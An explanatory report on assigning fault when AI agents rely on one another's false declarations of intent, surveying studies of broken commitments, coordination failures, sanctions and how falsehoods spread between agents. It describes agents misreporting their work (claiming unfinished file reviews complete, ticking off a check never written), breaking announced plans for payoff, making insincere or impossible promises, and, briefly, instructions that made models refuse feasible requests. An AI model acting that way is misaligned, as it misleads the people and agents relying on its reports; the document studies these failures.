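# Tracing fault when one AI agent acts on another's false declaration of intent

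## What a declaration of intent is and how it can be false

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that acts through tools or messages for a person or organisation. That person or organisation, called the operator, deploys the agent and is accountable for it. Agents working on connected tasks have to plan around what the others are about to do, and the simplest way to find out is for each agent to announce its plans. A declaration of intent is a message in which an agent tells others what it will do, by when and on what conditions.

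Announcements of this kind save work. Coding agents that share a repository tell one another which files they plan to change, so that two of them don't rewrite the same function at the same time. Agents that share a budget or computing cluster announce how much they will use, and the others adjust. If a seller has promised a delivery, the buyer's agent doesn't need to pay for a second order. These gains, and the losses when a declared plan isn't carried out, come from reliance, which here means that an agent chooses an action because it expects another agent to carry out its declared plan.

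A declaration of intent is usually harder to check than a report of fact at the time an agent sends it. If an agent reports "The tests passed", a log of the test run can show whether that is true. If it says on a Monday "I will deliver by Thursday", there is usually nothing to check the statement against yet. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of coding agents, separates three records of an agent's work: the plan the agent states, the log of actions that the surrounding software keeps, and the report the agent writes at the end. On Monday only the plan exists, and the agent wrote it. Other agents therefore have to decide whether to rely on a declaration when they have the least evidence for it.

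### The supplier example

On Monday an agent called Supplier tells another agent, Planner, that it will deliver 400 parts by Thursday. Planner tells Assembler, an agent that runs a production line, that the parts are coming, and Assembler cancels its backup order. Another agent, Checker, is supposed to confirm on Wednesday that the shipment has left, but it says nothing. No parts arrive, and the line stands idle.

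The harm falls on Assembler, which never exchanged a message with Supplier. Planner acted as a relay, an agent that passes on another agent's declaration, whether unchanged or altered. Supplier made a false declaration, meaning one that its later conduct did not match for any reason, including a warehouse fire. "Insincere declaration" is a narrower term for one that its author did not intend to carry out when making it. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls any mismatch between announcement and action a lie, although the researchers assigned the models their announcements.

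### Five ways the declaration can be false

Supplier may never have meant to deliver. Suppose it had already promised its whole stock to a larger customer, and wrote to Planner only to keep the order away from a rival. The declaration was then insincere when made, yet its wording could match an honest one exactly. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception in language models, explains that this case is hard because an investigator has to detect that the system was pursuing a goal, which a false output alone does not show. The survey lists four approaches: changing the incentives and watching whether behaviour changes, reading the model's written reasoning, comparing stated intentions with later acts, and probing the model's internal states. Comparing intentions with acts is the easiest of these for an outsider, but on its own it cannot distinguish an insincere Supplier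 from one that meant to deliver and was prevented.

An agent can also declare in good faith that it will do something it has no means of doing. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises of later action that nothing in an agent's tools or running environment can carry out. It distinguishes three causes, any of which could apply to Supplier. Supplier may have no tool for booking a shipment. It may need to act on Wednesday but run only when a message arrives, with no scheduler to wake it. Or the delivery may depend on a haulier that Supplier has no power to engage. Anyone who knows the agent's configuration can detect such a promise on Monday, whereas other declarations cannot be checked before their deadline. In practice that person is Supplier's operator, because Planner cannot see the configuration.

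The same experiment suggests why models make these promises. Tang and colleagues put 293 follow-up requests, such as reminders and callbacks, to four small open-weight models that had no tools and no information about their environment. Of the responses, 37.2% contained an impossible promise and another 8.7% claimed an action that had never happened. Adding a short paragraph about what the models could and could not do between messages reduced the combined failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0%. Much of the problem therefore looks like ignorance of the environment, though models still failed in a quarter of responses when they had this information. The automatic checker flagged somewhat too many failures, but after correcting for that, the researchers still put the original rate at 31.5% or more. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4% of the same cases, though it also judged its own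 replies. It mostly declined the requests or explained what the user could do instead. In a related fault, some models that did have the tools promised a reminder but never made the call to set it. In the example, Supplier could have booked the haulier on Monday and did not.

Supplier may instead have had both the parts and the intention on Monday, then given the parts to a customer who paid more on Tuesday, without telling Planner. Agents often drop planned steps. In the 2,646 coding sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a plan with the actions that followed, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the stated steps. The figure is rough because a language model extracted the plans, and in a hand-checked sample about a fifth of the steps it listed did not appear in the text. Sessions that strayed far from the plan were no more likely to need human correction afterwards.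 A coding agent working alone can change its plan without hurting anyone, but Supplier's change does damage because Assembler has already acted on the old plan, so much of the fault lies in Supplier's failure to tell Planner.

The declaration can change on its way to the agent that relies on it. Suppose Supplier wrote that it would deliver by Thursday if its steel arrived on Tuesday, and Planner left out the condition when passing this on. The steel came late, so Supplier did not break its word, but Assembler was left waiting for parts that had been promised only conditionally. Even when there is no condition to drop, "the parts are coming" leaves out the number, the deadline and the name of the agent that made the promise. One older standard message removes the name by design. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002), an industry body that wrote standards for communication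 between software agents, defined a "propagate" message for passing requests through chains of brokers. An agent that forwards it replaces the sender's name with its own, on both the outer message and the message inside.

A relay such as Planner can also pass on a false statement word for word without checking it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Claude Opus 5 can relay claims from subagents (helper agents it has delegated work to) to users without verifying them.

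Finally, Supplier may report on Wednesday that the parts have shipped when they have not. This is a false statement of fact rather than of intent, and checking a shipping log would expose it at once. It belongs here because it keeps Assembler relying on the false declaration during the last hours in which it could have reordered. Smyth and colleagues measured reports of this kind by asking twelve models to review sets of files and comparing each final report with the run's transcript, which requires no guess about intent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not touched every file, even under a lenient rule that counted a file as touched on the basis of one distinctive line. Of those incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete and another 27.5% did not mention the gap.

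An agent that abandons its plan may well also give a false report of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further a coding agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan instead of the actions. They draw no conclusion about intent, and the same pattern would appear if agents habitually relied on their plans when summarising. If the pattern holds outside coding, a Supplier that dropped the delivery on Tuesday is likely to send an update on Wednesday that reads as if the delivery were on course.

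By staying silent, Checker neglected a duty it had before anything went wrong, but it made no false declaration. If Planner and Assembler took the silence for confirmation, they relied on a confirmation that Checker had not given.

### Two accounts of what a declaration means

Whether Supplier did anything wrong on Monday, and whether anyone else could show it, depends on what its message meant. Research on agent communication offers two main accounts of what such a message means.

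FIPA defined its messages by the mental states of the sender. An agent that accepts a request to do something replies with "agree". Slightly simplified, with *i* for the sender and *j* for the receiver, the definition is:

agree(*j*, act, φ) ≡ inform(*j*, I*ᵢ* Done(act, φ))

The expression I*ᵢ* Done(act, φ) means that agent *i* intends to perform the act once condition φ holds. An agent that agrees to deliver parts is therefore informing the other agent that it intends to deliver them. Every "inform" has a sincerity condition, which requires the sender to believe what it tells the receiver. FIPA's logic also assumes that agents are never mistaken about their own mental states, so a Supplier that believes it intends to deliver does intend to.

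When Planner receives the message, it may conclude that Supplier intends to deliver. Whether it should also expect the parts to arrive depends on its trust in Supplier. Supplier has used the language correctly if it meant what it wrote, even if it then fails to deliver. If it never meant it, it has misused the language, but the standard contains no procedure for detecting this, and a footnote excludes agents that may not want to be sincere from the standard's scope.

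The abandoned plan does not fit this account well. FIPA defines an intention as a goal that the agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved or unachievable. Under a strict reading, a Supplier that sells the parts to a better customer on Tuesday never had such an intention, so an ordinary change of mind makes its earlier declaration insincere. Elsewhere, the same document allows for an agent that drops an intention and tells the other party.

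Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, rejected definitions of this kind in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. He argued that communication is public while beliefs and intentions are private, and that nobody can verify them without access to how an agent is built inside. Even full access might not be enough, because theories of belief and intention do not single out one set of mental states for a given design. FIPA's own text partly supports this objection, since it allows that an agent's intentions may be merely implicit in the call stack of a simple Java program. The problem is worst in open systems, where different organisations build the agents and have no reason to show one another the code.

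Singh's alternative treats a declaration as a commitment, a public obligation that one agent owes to another. In an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder intended, and a promise between agents should work the same way. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Singh argues that a speaker makes three claims with every message, and writes each as a commitment. In the table, *x* is Supplier, *y* is Planner, *G* is the group in which they deal with each other and *p* is the delivery. C(*x*, *y*, …) means that *x* is committed to *y* that something is so, R picks out the actual course of events, F means "eventually", *x*I means "*x* intends" and ⇝ is a strict form of "if … then".

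| What Supplier vouches for | Formula | When the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The parts will arrive | C(*x*, *y*, RF*p*) | Supplier does not deliver, for whatever reason |
| Supplier intends to deliver them | C(*x*, *y*, *x*IF*p*) | The declaration was insincere |
| Supplier can do what it promises | C(*x*, *G*, promise(*x*, *y*, *p*) ⇝ RF*p*) | The delivery was impossible from the start |

The scheme also applies when an agent relays a declaration. When Planner tells Assembler that the parts are coming, it vouches in its own name that this is true, that it believes it and that it has reason to know it. The last claim is weak because Planner's only evidence is Supplier's message. If Planner had written "Supplier says that the parts are coming", it would have vouched only for having received that message.

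An outside observer can check such commitments without inspecting any agent's internals, by keeping a list of those that the messages create, change or cancel and comparing it with events. But each commitment needs a deadline. The formula for the delivery requires only that the parts arrive eventually, so no delay, however long, could show that the promise was broken. Tang and colleagues, who build on Singh's work, include a time window in their definition of a commitment, along with the debtor, the creditor, the action, the condition that triggers it and the terms of release. If the deadline is Thursday, the observer can tell by the end of that day whether the promise was kept.

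Such an observer cannot tell whether an agent was sincere. Singh keeps the claim about intention in the scheme but concedes that agents in open environments cannot safely determine one another's sincerity. On Thursday night the observer marks the delivery commitment as broken, whether Supplier lied, had no scheduler or took a better offer. Establishing whether Supplier was able to keep the commitment requires evidence from inside its configuration or a ruling from an authority that all the agents accept, and agents from unrelated firms may have no such authority.

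Later work has developed the commitment view. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti proposed a message library that keeps a syntax compatible with FIPA's but defines messages by their effects on commitments. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) represents obligations as tokens that one agent can delegate to another, with a record of each transfer, so that an investigator can trace an obligation back to the party responsible for it. That would help if Supplier had handed the delivery on to a subcontractor. It would help less with the message that caused the damage here, because Planner only passed news on to Assembler and did not delegate anything.

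### What tracing has to answer

A list of broken commitments is not enough to identify the agent at fault. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, reviewed how several disciplines describe accountability and found a common core in which one party owes another an account over a particular domain, and the other may question that account and pass judgment on it. In the example, these relations do not match who was harmed, because Supplier made its promise to Planner, but the loss fell on Assembler, to which Supplier had promised nothing.

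An investigator first has to establish who said what to whom, because Assembler holds only Planner's version. The next questions are whether Supplier kept the declaration as worded, including any conditions, and whether anyone had cancelled it or released Supplier from it. Whether the declaration was sincere is a separate question that depends on what Supplier knew and planned on Monday. The law also treats a promise made with no intention of performing it differently from one that was merely broken. A broken or insincere declaration may not have caused the harm. If the backup firm had also run out of parts, the line would have stood idle whatever Supplier wrote. Other agents may also have had a duty to catch the problem in time. Checker plainly had one, but it is less clear whether Planner should have asked Supplier for proof before passing the news on, or whether Assembler should have asked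 whose promise it was before cancelling the backup order.

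## How often AI agents depart from their announced plans, and what changes the rate

AI agents make false declarations in about 4% to more than 80% of cases, depending on the experiment. Most of this variation comes from how the experiments were designed, especially whether the agent gained by departing from its plan and whether it could carry the plan out. The rates are highest in games where the agent can gain by abandoning its plan, as Supplier can when a better-paying customer turns up on Tuesday.

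### When breaking the announcement pays

In April 2026, Shi and colleagues tested nine language models on six standard games with three to five players each. In the fishing game, every player catches between 0 and 5 fish, and if the total exceeds three per player, the fishery collapses and nobody gets anything. The other games involve splitting a restaurant bill, paying into a shared fund, volunteering for an unpleasant job, going to a bar that is fun only when fewer than half the players go, and working on a joint project that pays according to the lowest effort any player makes. The players announce their moves in public, see one another's announcements and then move in private. In each test, a model played as just one of the players. The researchers supplied all the announcements, tested every distinct combination of them, and counted the model's most common choice over five attempts as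 its move.

They define the incentive to deviate as

Γ*ᵢ*(*a*) = max*ᵦ* *uᵢ*(*b*, *a*₋*ᵢ*) − *uᵢ*(*a*), with the maximum over every move *b* open to player *i*.

Here *a* is the full list of announced moves, *a*₋*ᵢ* is the same list without player *i*, and *uᵢ* is player *i*'s payoff. The formula gives what a player gains by switching to its best move while everyone else does as announced. Suppose one of three fishers has announced a catch of 2 and the others 4 each. The total of 10 is over the limit of 9, so if all three catch what they announced, they get nothing. If the first fisher catches 1 instead, the total falls to 9 and that fisher gets one fish rather than none, so Γ is 1.

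The researchers sorted deviations by their effect on the player and on the group. The last column of the table shows how often a model made each class of deviation when one was available.

| Class | Player's own payoff | Outcome for the group | Rate when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | 27.7% |
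| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | 19.3% |

Overall, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate for individual models ranged from 29.4% (Qwen3-30B) to 68.2% (Gemini 3 Flash). The "win-win" label depends on the other players all keeping their word. In the volunteering game, a player that has announced "yes" gains a dollar by dropping out if another player has also announced "yes". If both drop out for that reason, every player loses five dollars.

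The 56.6% is the rate at which models broke promises assigned to them, not promises they chose to make. The prompt contained a plan that the model had "publicly announced" and an instruction to maximise its payoff. Because no model chose its announcement, none of these "lies" could have been an insincere declaration. Shi and colleagues defend the design because it presents every model with the same choices. They add that a model willing to break an assigned commitment would probably break its own as well, but this is a guess, and a model that is free to choose might simply announce what it plans to do.

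Some models deviated at rates that strongly suggest they were following the instruction about payoffs. In the shared-fund game, a player can contribute 0 to 5 tokens, and contributing nothing always gives the highest payoff. A player that ignored its announcement and maximised its payoff would therefore depart from five of the six possible announcements, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B all deviated at that rate. Qwen3-30B never deviated in this game, but it also missed most of the profitable deviations in the joint project, so poor arithmetic may partly explain why it kept to its announcements.

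The models' explanations for their deviations seldom mentioned breaking a promise. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the explanations for 20,428 deviations on a five-level scale of awareness. About half (10,132) scored 1 because they never mentioned the announcement. Level 2 is for explanations that mention it only as a fact, and level 3 is for those that acknowledge the change in neutral words such as "reconsidering". Only 967 (under 5%) scored 4, for words such as "lie" or "break promise", and 2,359 scored 5, for strategic reasoning, such as that nobody could see the move. The announcement was missing from 83% of GPT-5-mini's explanations and 26% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

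Shi and colleagues interpret this as unreflective pursuit of payoff, with little deliberate deception. The evidence for this is thin, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning and some providers filter the reasoning their models show. The models' explanations can also be wrong about motives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 5 fish after an announcement of 0 and explained that it had announced 0 "to encourage others to catch more", although the researchers had written that announcement.

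### When cheap talk is worth believing

Game theorists call an announcement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds no one. A listener still has reason to believe it when the speaker will want to keep its word once the listener acts on it, and when the speaker has nothing to gain from misleading the listener.

The joint project meets both conditions. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. Suppose a player announces 5, and the others believe it and put in 5. The player earns 15 − 10 = 5 if it keeps its word but only 12 − 8 = 4 if it eases off to 4, so Γ is zero. A player that secretly plans an effort of 3 also gains nothing by announcing 5, because extra effort from the others does not raise the group's lowest effort. In the shared fund, by contrast, a promise to contribute carries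 no information, because every player does best by contributing nothing, whatever it said.

Players lose this benefit when researchers assign their announcements. In the joint project, the researchers often gave players mismatched announcements, so the best reply was to match the lowest figure among the other players' announcements. GPT-5 deviated in 83% of those scenarios too. If the players had been free to talk, they could all have announced 5 and would have had no reason to deviate.

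Planner can therefore learn something from Supplier's message on Monday if Supplier is paid only on delivery and gains nothing else from being believed. But Planner learns nothing from it if Supplier wants to keep the order from a rival, because Supplier would then send the same message whether or not it meant to deliver. The possibility of another order next month would also give Supplier a reason to keep its word, but these games did not test that effect because each ended after one move.

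### Coding agents that share a goal

Agents with no reason to cheat one another also fail to do what they announced, so temptation can't be the whole explanation. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two coding agents different features to add to the same program, in 652 tasks drawn from twelve open-source libraries. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message its partner at any time, but couldn't see its partner's files. Software then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

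Working alone, GPT-5 completed 315 of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307. A pair of GPT-5 agents completed 183, and a pair of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents completed 168. In a small trial on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messages reduced merge conflicts, which arise when both agents change the same lines. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs that opened with a plan and 51.5% of the others. But across five models, the final success rate was about the same with messages (17.1%) as without them (17.6%). The agents told each other where they would edit, but much less about what the code would do. In one case, a pair exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers and files. One agent reported the wrong default value for a setting, and neither agent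 noticed the error.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down. They attributed 32% to commitments, meaning that an agent did not do what it had promised or that the pair never made the promise checkable. In another 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. In the largest group, 42%, one agent had stated its plan clearly and the other carried on as if the work would not happen. Ignoring a true declaration thus caused more of these failures than relying on a false one. With only 50 runs, the share due to commitments could plausibly lie anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half. We also can't calculate what proportion of their promises the agents broke, because the study covered only failures and nobody counted the promises that were kept.

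In one broken promise, an agent told its partner that it would add a bypass check at lines 100 to 104, where it would run first in a particular function. The agent later reported the work as complete, with a tick, but the merged code contained no such check. The partner had relied on the claim and could not see the first agent's copy of the code, although software can verify a promise this specific.

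The models in that study date from 2025. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) reports on newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8. The agents work for two developers with separate requests. In clashing pairs of tasks, the requests conflict over the same code, though a solution to both exists. In complementary pairs, the two pieces of code have to fit together through a shared interface. A single Opus 4.8 agent succeeded on 62% of clashing tasks and 86% of complementary ones. With two agents that didn't know about each other, those rates fell to 16% and 57%. The table shows the results when the agents knew they had a partner.

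| Model and tasks | One agent, both tasks | Two agents, no messages | Two agents, messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Khatua and colleagues | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Khatua and colleagues | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, clashing tasks, Mediratta and colleagues | 62% | 26% | up to 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, complementary tasks, Mediratta and colleagues | 86% | 60% | up to 77% |

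The two sets of tasks differ too much for the table to show progress or decline between models. Mediratta and colleagues discarded clashing tasks that a simple merge of two correct solutions would have solved. Among the setups with messages, agents did best when they had to announce each intended change and settle it with their partner before continuing. Declarations of intent therefore helped somewhat when the procedure required both agents to respond to them.

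The conversations had improved on those in the older study. Most dealt with the right piece of code, and the agents reached a concrete agreement on names, interfaces or who would edit what in 59% of conversations about clashing tasks and 74% of those about complementary ones. The agents often tried to keep these agreements but failed. Some caused conflicts just by changing quotation marks or the order of imports in shared lines. In other runs, each agent left the merging to its partner. About a third of the messages went unread, and recipients read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Mediratta and colleagues give no overall rate of broken promises, so it is unknown whether newer models break fewer of them.

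Agents did much better taking turns than working in parallel. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 54% of clashing tasks and 77% of complementary ones, at about the same cost. The second agent could read the code instead of relying on an announcement. However, each agent has to wait for the previous one to finish, which would be unworkable with a hundred agents.

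### Promises without the means or the authority

An agent may also fail to do what it promised because it lacks the means, rather than because of temptation or poor coordination. In their October 2026 study, Tang and colleagues also varied the models' tools, and counted a feasible promise as a failure if the model never made the necessary tool call. Giving the four small models a clock, a calculator and a document search reduced their failure rate from 45.9% to 32.8%. When the researchers added further abilities one at a time to these basic tools, the rate fell to 28.8% with memory across conversations, 23.7% with a way to pass requests to human staff, and 14.8% with a scheduler.

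They also tried three remedies. The first is the paragraph of facts that nearly halved failures in models without tools. The second adds an instruction to call the right tool or decline. In the third, a checker inspects each finished reply and sends any faulty promise back to the model to rewrite. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with scheduler |
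|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Giving the model facts alone helped only when it had no way to act. Instructions made models refuse to set reminders that they could have set. Checking worked best, but its rewriting step removes the promise without setting the reminder. Applied to Supplier, checking would have stopped Monday's false declaration. Supplier still wouldn't have delivered, but Assembler would have been better off because its backup order would have been in place.

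These rates depend heavily on the requests. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and models without tools failed on 51.7% of those, compared with 26.2% of the requests from a collection of voice-assistant commands. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate fell from 4.4% without tools to 3% with a scheduler. The models made all their promises to human users, and they may well behave differently towards other agents.

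An agent can also abandon a promise because somebody tells it to. Only the party it made the promise to, such as Planner in Supplier's case, should be able to release it from that promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in scripted workplace chats. Larger models and models that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, while smaller ones kept promises even after the right party had released them. Nearly all the models resumed a released promise when a bystander told them to. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily a more reliable partner, because it may follow the latest instruction too readily. The paper proposes a rule about who may release a promise and a ledger in which the agent records the status of each promise.

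### Contracts, sanctions and deposits

The clearest evidence that penalties can make agents keep their word predates today's language-model agents. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind studied agents playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate before moving simultaneously. The agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and they negotiated through a fixed protocol instead of conversation. A contract between two players listed the moves each could make on the next turn, and any other move broke it.

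The researchers first made contracts impossible to break. Agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. With a simpler contract that only ruled out attacks on each other, the advantage was at most 56%. These figures show how much reliable declarations help agents win the game.

The researchers then let agents break contracts. Even simple deviators, which agreed to one move but played another if they preferred it, won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements. To counter this, the researchers gave agents a tendency to retaliate against contract-breakers. When most players retaliated, simple deviators won less often than agents that kept their agreements.

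A deviator that adapted to these opponents did best by breaking agreements very rarely, though it still kept a slight advantage. Retaliating also hurt the agents that did it, so agents that could keep learning would have some reason to stop retaliating. Retaliation worked largely because the deviator could adapt to it and because other players could see each breach on the board on the next turn. Assembler could not have seen Supplier sell the parts.

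A deposit puts a price on the same idea. Supplier would hand over a sum on Monday and lose it if somebody proved that it had broken its promise. If *D* is the deposit and *q* the probability of proof, breaking the promise stops paying when

*q* × *D* > Γ.

In the three-player shared fund, a player gains 2.5 tokens by announcing a contribution of 5 and then giving none. If the breach were certain to be proved, any deposit above 2.5 tokens would remove the temptation. If it were proved only half the time, the deposit would have to exceed 5. The formula accounts only for Supplier's gain, so a deposit large enough to deter it might cover very little of Assembler's loss. The formula also assumes that the agent weighs the penalty. A Supplier with no scheduler would forfeit its deposit without having decided to break its word, though the loss might persuade its operator to fix the configuration.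 Shi and colleagues did not penalize deviations, so their games provide no evidence of how language models would respond to a penalty.

Penalties have had modest effects in large simulated networks. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) simulated up to 500 agents, most of them trained by reinforcement learning. A supervising program recorded their actions, checked for violations of general rules and intervened against the agents it rated most responsible. It could lower an agent's rewards, alter its decision rule or restrict its connections. Violations fell in 96% of 324 experimental conditions compared with ordinary training, but the median reduction was only 11.9%. The paper's theorem guarantees only that the long-run share of bad interactions stays below 100% if an agent loses more from interventions than it can gain by cheating. In a case like Supplier's, one of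 the three interventions would be unavailable, because a company cannot alter the decision rule of another company's agent.

Language-model agents may not respond to punishment. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt a simulated town in which agents running on Grok models could steal, assault one another and set fire to buildings. In one experiment, victims could report crimes from anywhere, and a signed record of every action supported 92% of their reports, against 42% when only witnesses were available. There were also fewer crimes with the record in four of five paired runs. But sanctioned agents did not change their behaviour, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, whose prompt encouraged it to cause conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and went on to commit most of the crimes.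 Some offenders then retaliated against the agents that had reported them.

The town is weak evidence about promises because it involved crimes, one family of models and an offender whose instructions pushed it towards trouble. Still, a plausible reason for the contrast with Diplomacy is that the Diplomacy deviator could change its strategy in response to retaliation, whereas a deployed language model usually keeps the same weights and instructions after a penalty. A fine on Supplier might then work only through its operator, who can change the prompt, replace the model or stop using the agent.

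In the town, blocking forbidden acts before they took effect worked better than punishing them. Under the strictest rules, the software blocked all 341 attempted crimes over 18 runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues were testing a rule system they had designed, but they registered their plans in advance and reported every run. Signing each action without enforcing the rules did not change the amount of crime. For promises, the equivalent of blocking is a binding contract like those in the first Diplomacy experiment. A stock system that reserved the 400 parts when Supplier made its promise could have blocked Tuesday's sale to another customer. It could not have prevented a warehouse fire, or booked a haulier that Supplier had no authority to engage.

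## How a false declaration spreads from agent to agent

Suppose Supplier's promise on Monday was insincere. Planner believes it, builds the week's schedule around it and passes the news on without naming Supplier. Assembler cancels its backup order and tells Retailer, an agent that sells the finished machines, that 100 will be ready on Friday. Retailer then promises those machines to customers. Assembler and Retailer both mean what they say, but Supplier's false declaration has made theirs false too, and neither mentions Supplier or the parts.

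*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failures in real agent systems and found a median of five hops between an error's origin and its first symptom. Most commonly, an agent formed a false belief about the task and sent it to another agent, which acted on it.

Not every declaration can start such a sequence. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, counts a plan as an abandoned agreement only if the agent stated it definitely enough for a partner to rely on it, then broke it without warning. "I might take wood" is too vague to count. By the same reasoning, Assembler might have kept its backup order if it had heard that the parts would "probably" come. But words like "probably" are among the first to disappear when agents pass a message on.

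### Lost hedges and lost sources

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article along a chain of 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and an instruction to share the important parts. On average, 8.8 of 26 details in the article reached the end, and most of the losses came in the first 20 relays. Hedges had a half-life of one relay, though the statements they qualified often survived. Quotes and percentages lasted one to three relays, while quantities and sums of money had half-lives of more than 100. Planner could therefore easily lose a "probably" and still pass on "400 parts". An explicit condition such as "if our steel arrives on Tuesday" might last longer than a hedge, but the article contained none.

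Relaying can make a claim sound less certain as well as more certain. In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started from ten versions of one text, ranging from very tentative to extremely assertive. After 100 relays, all ten were close to 4.4 on a 10-point scale of assertiveness. A recipient would thus be unable to tell whether the original promise was a guarantee or a vague hope. Both experiments used a single model, and the instruction invited agents to shorten the text, so a relay told to copy word for word should do better. But *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) found a similar problem in a system that interviews a sender, extracts the content and answers the recipient's questions. The system presented stated facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

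When a message doesn't name its original source, an agent can also mistake one report for two. *LaunderBench* (2026) distinguishes testimony, which comes from a source that established the fact directly, from hearsay, which has passed through at least one intermediary that did not. "Planner told me" could be either, depending on whether Planner established the fact itself. If Checker repeats Planner's news to Assembler, which has already heard it from Planner, Assembler has two messages that both rest only on Supplier's word. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that an agent counts the same evidence twice if it treats a relayed message as a new observation.

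Suppose Assembler starts at even odds that the parts will come, and a supplier that will deliver is three times as likely to send such a promise as one that won't. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Counting the same report twice raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%, which could be enough to make Assembler cancel the backup.

### A model of the spread

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats a falsehood passing between agents much like an infection spreading through a population. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output states the claim, or if it would not have reached its conclusion or taken its action without that claim in its input. Assembler's cancellation counts as adoption under this test, even if the cancellation message never mentions the promised parts.

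Let *sᵢ*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*. The probability for the next round is:

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *aᵢⱼ* *sⱼ*(*t*))]

Here *aᵢⱼ* is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s messages and 0 otherwise. The transmission rate β is the probability that an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The correction rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in one round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or meeting outside evidence. The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it. In the second term, the product is the chance that none of the agent's sources convinces it, so the square bracket gives the chance that at least one does. The formula treats each source's attempt as independent of the others.

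While few agents have adopted the claim, this simplifies to a growth factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) per round. *A* is the table of all the *aᵢⱼ*, and ρ(*A*) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If every agent reads the same number of others, the spectral radius equals that number. A falsehood grows at first when

βρ(*A*) > δ.

Imagine that Supplier, Planner, Assembler and Checker share one chat, so that each reads the other three and ρ(*A*) is 3. For fully connected groups, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. Then βρ(*A*) is 1.11, far above δ, and the growth factor is 0.975 + 1.11 = 2.085, so adoption roughly doubles in each early round. Starting with Supplier's claim alone, the full equation gives these expected shares of the group:

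| Round | Share of agents that have adopted the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 89% |

Growth slows because few agents are left to convince. The two rates come from groups of five, whose spectral radius is 4, so applying them to a group of four is only an illustration.

There are better reasons to be careful with these estimates. The researchers measured spread with a meaningless codeword and counted an agent as infected if it repeated the codeword exactly. This measures copying and reveals little about whether an agent would rely on a claim. They also fitted two parameters to only four points on an average curve, so a close fit is only weak support for the model. The estimate of β was 0.37 in the fully connected group, 0.67 in a star, where a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, and 0.92 in a one-way chain. The model is meant to separate how easily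 agents accept a claim from who talks to whom, but the estimates of β evidently mix the two.

The threshold fails for a one-way chain. No message returns to an agent that has already passed it on, so the chain's spectral radius is zero and βρ(*A*) can never exceed δ. Yet in the chain experiment, 92% of agents had adopted the codeword by the last round. The threshold indicates whether a falsehood can keep multiplying through loops, but a falsehood needs to reach Assembler only once to make it cancel an order. With β at 0.92, it would cross the two links from Supplier to Assembler at the first attempt with probability 0.92², or about 85%.

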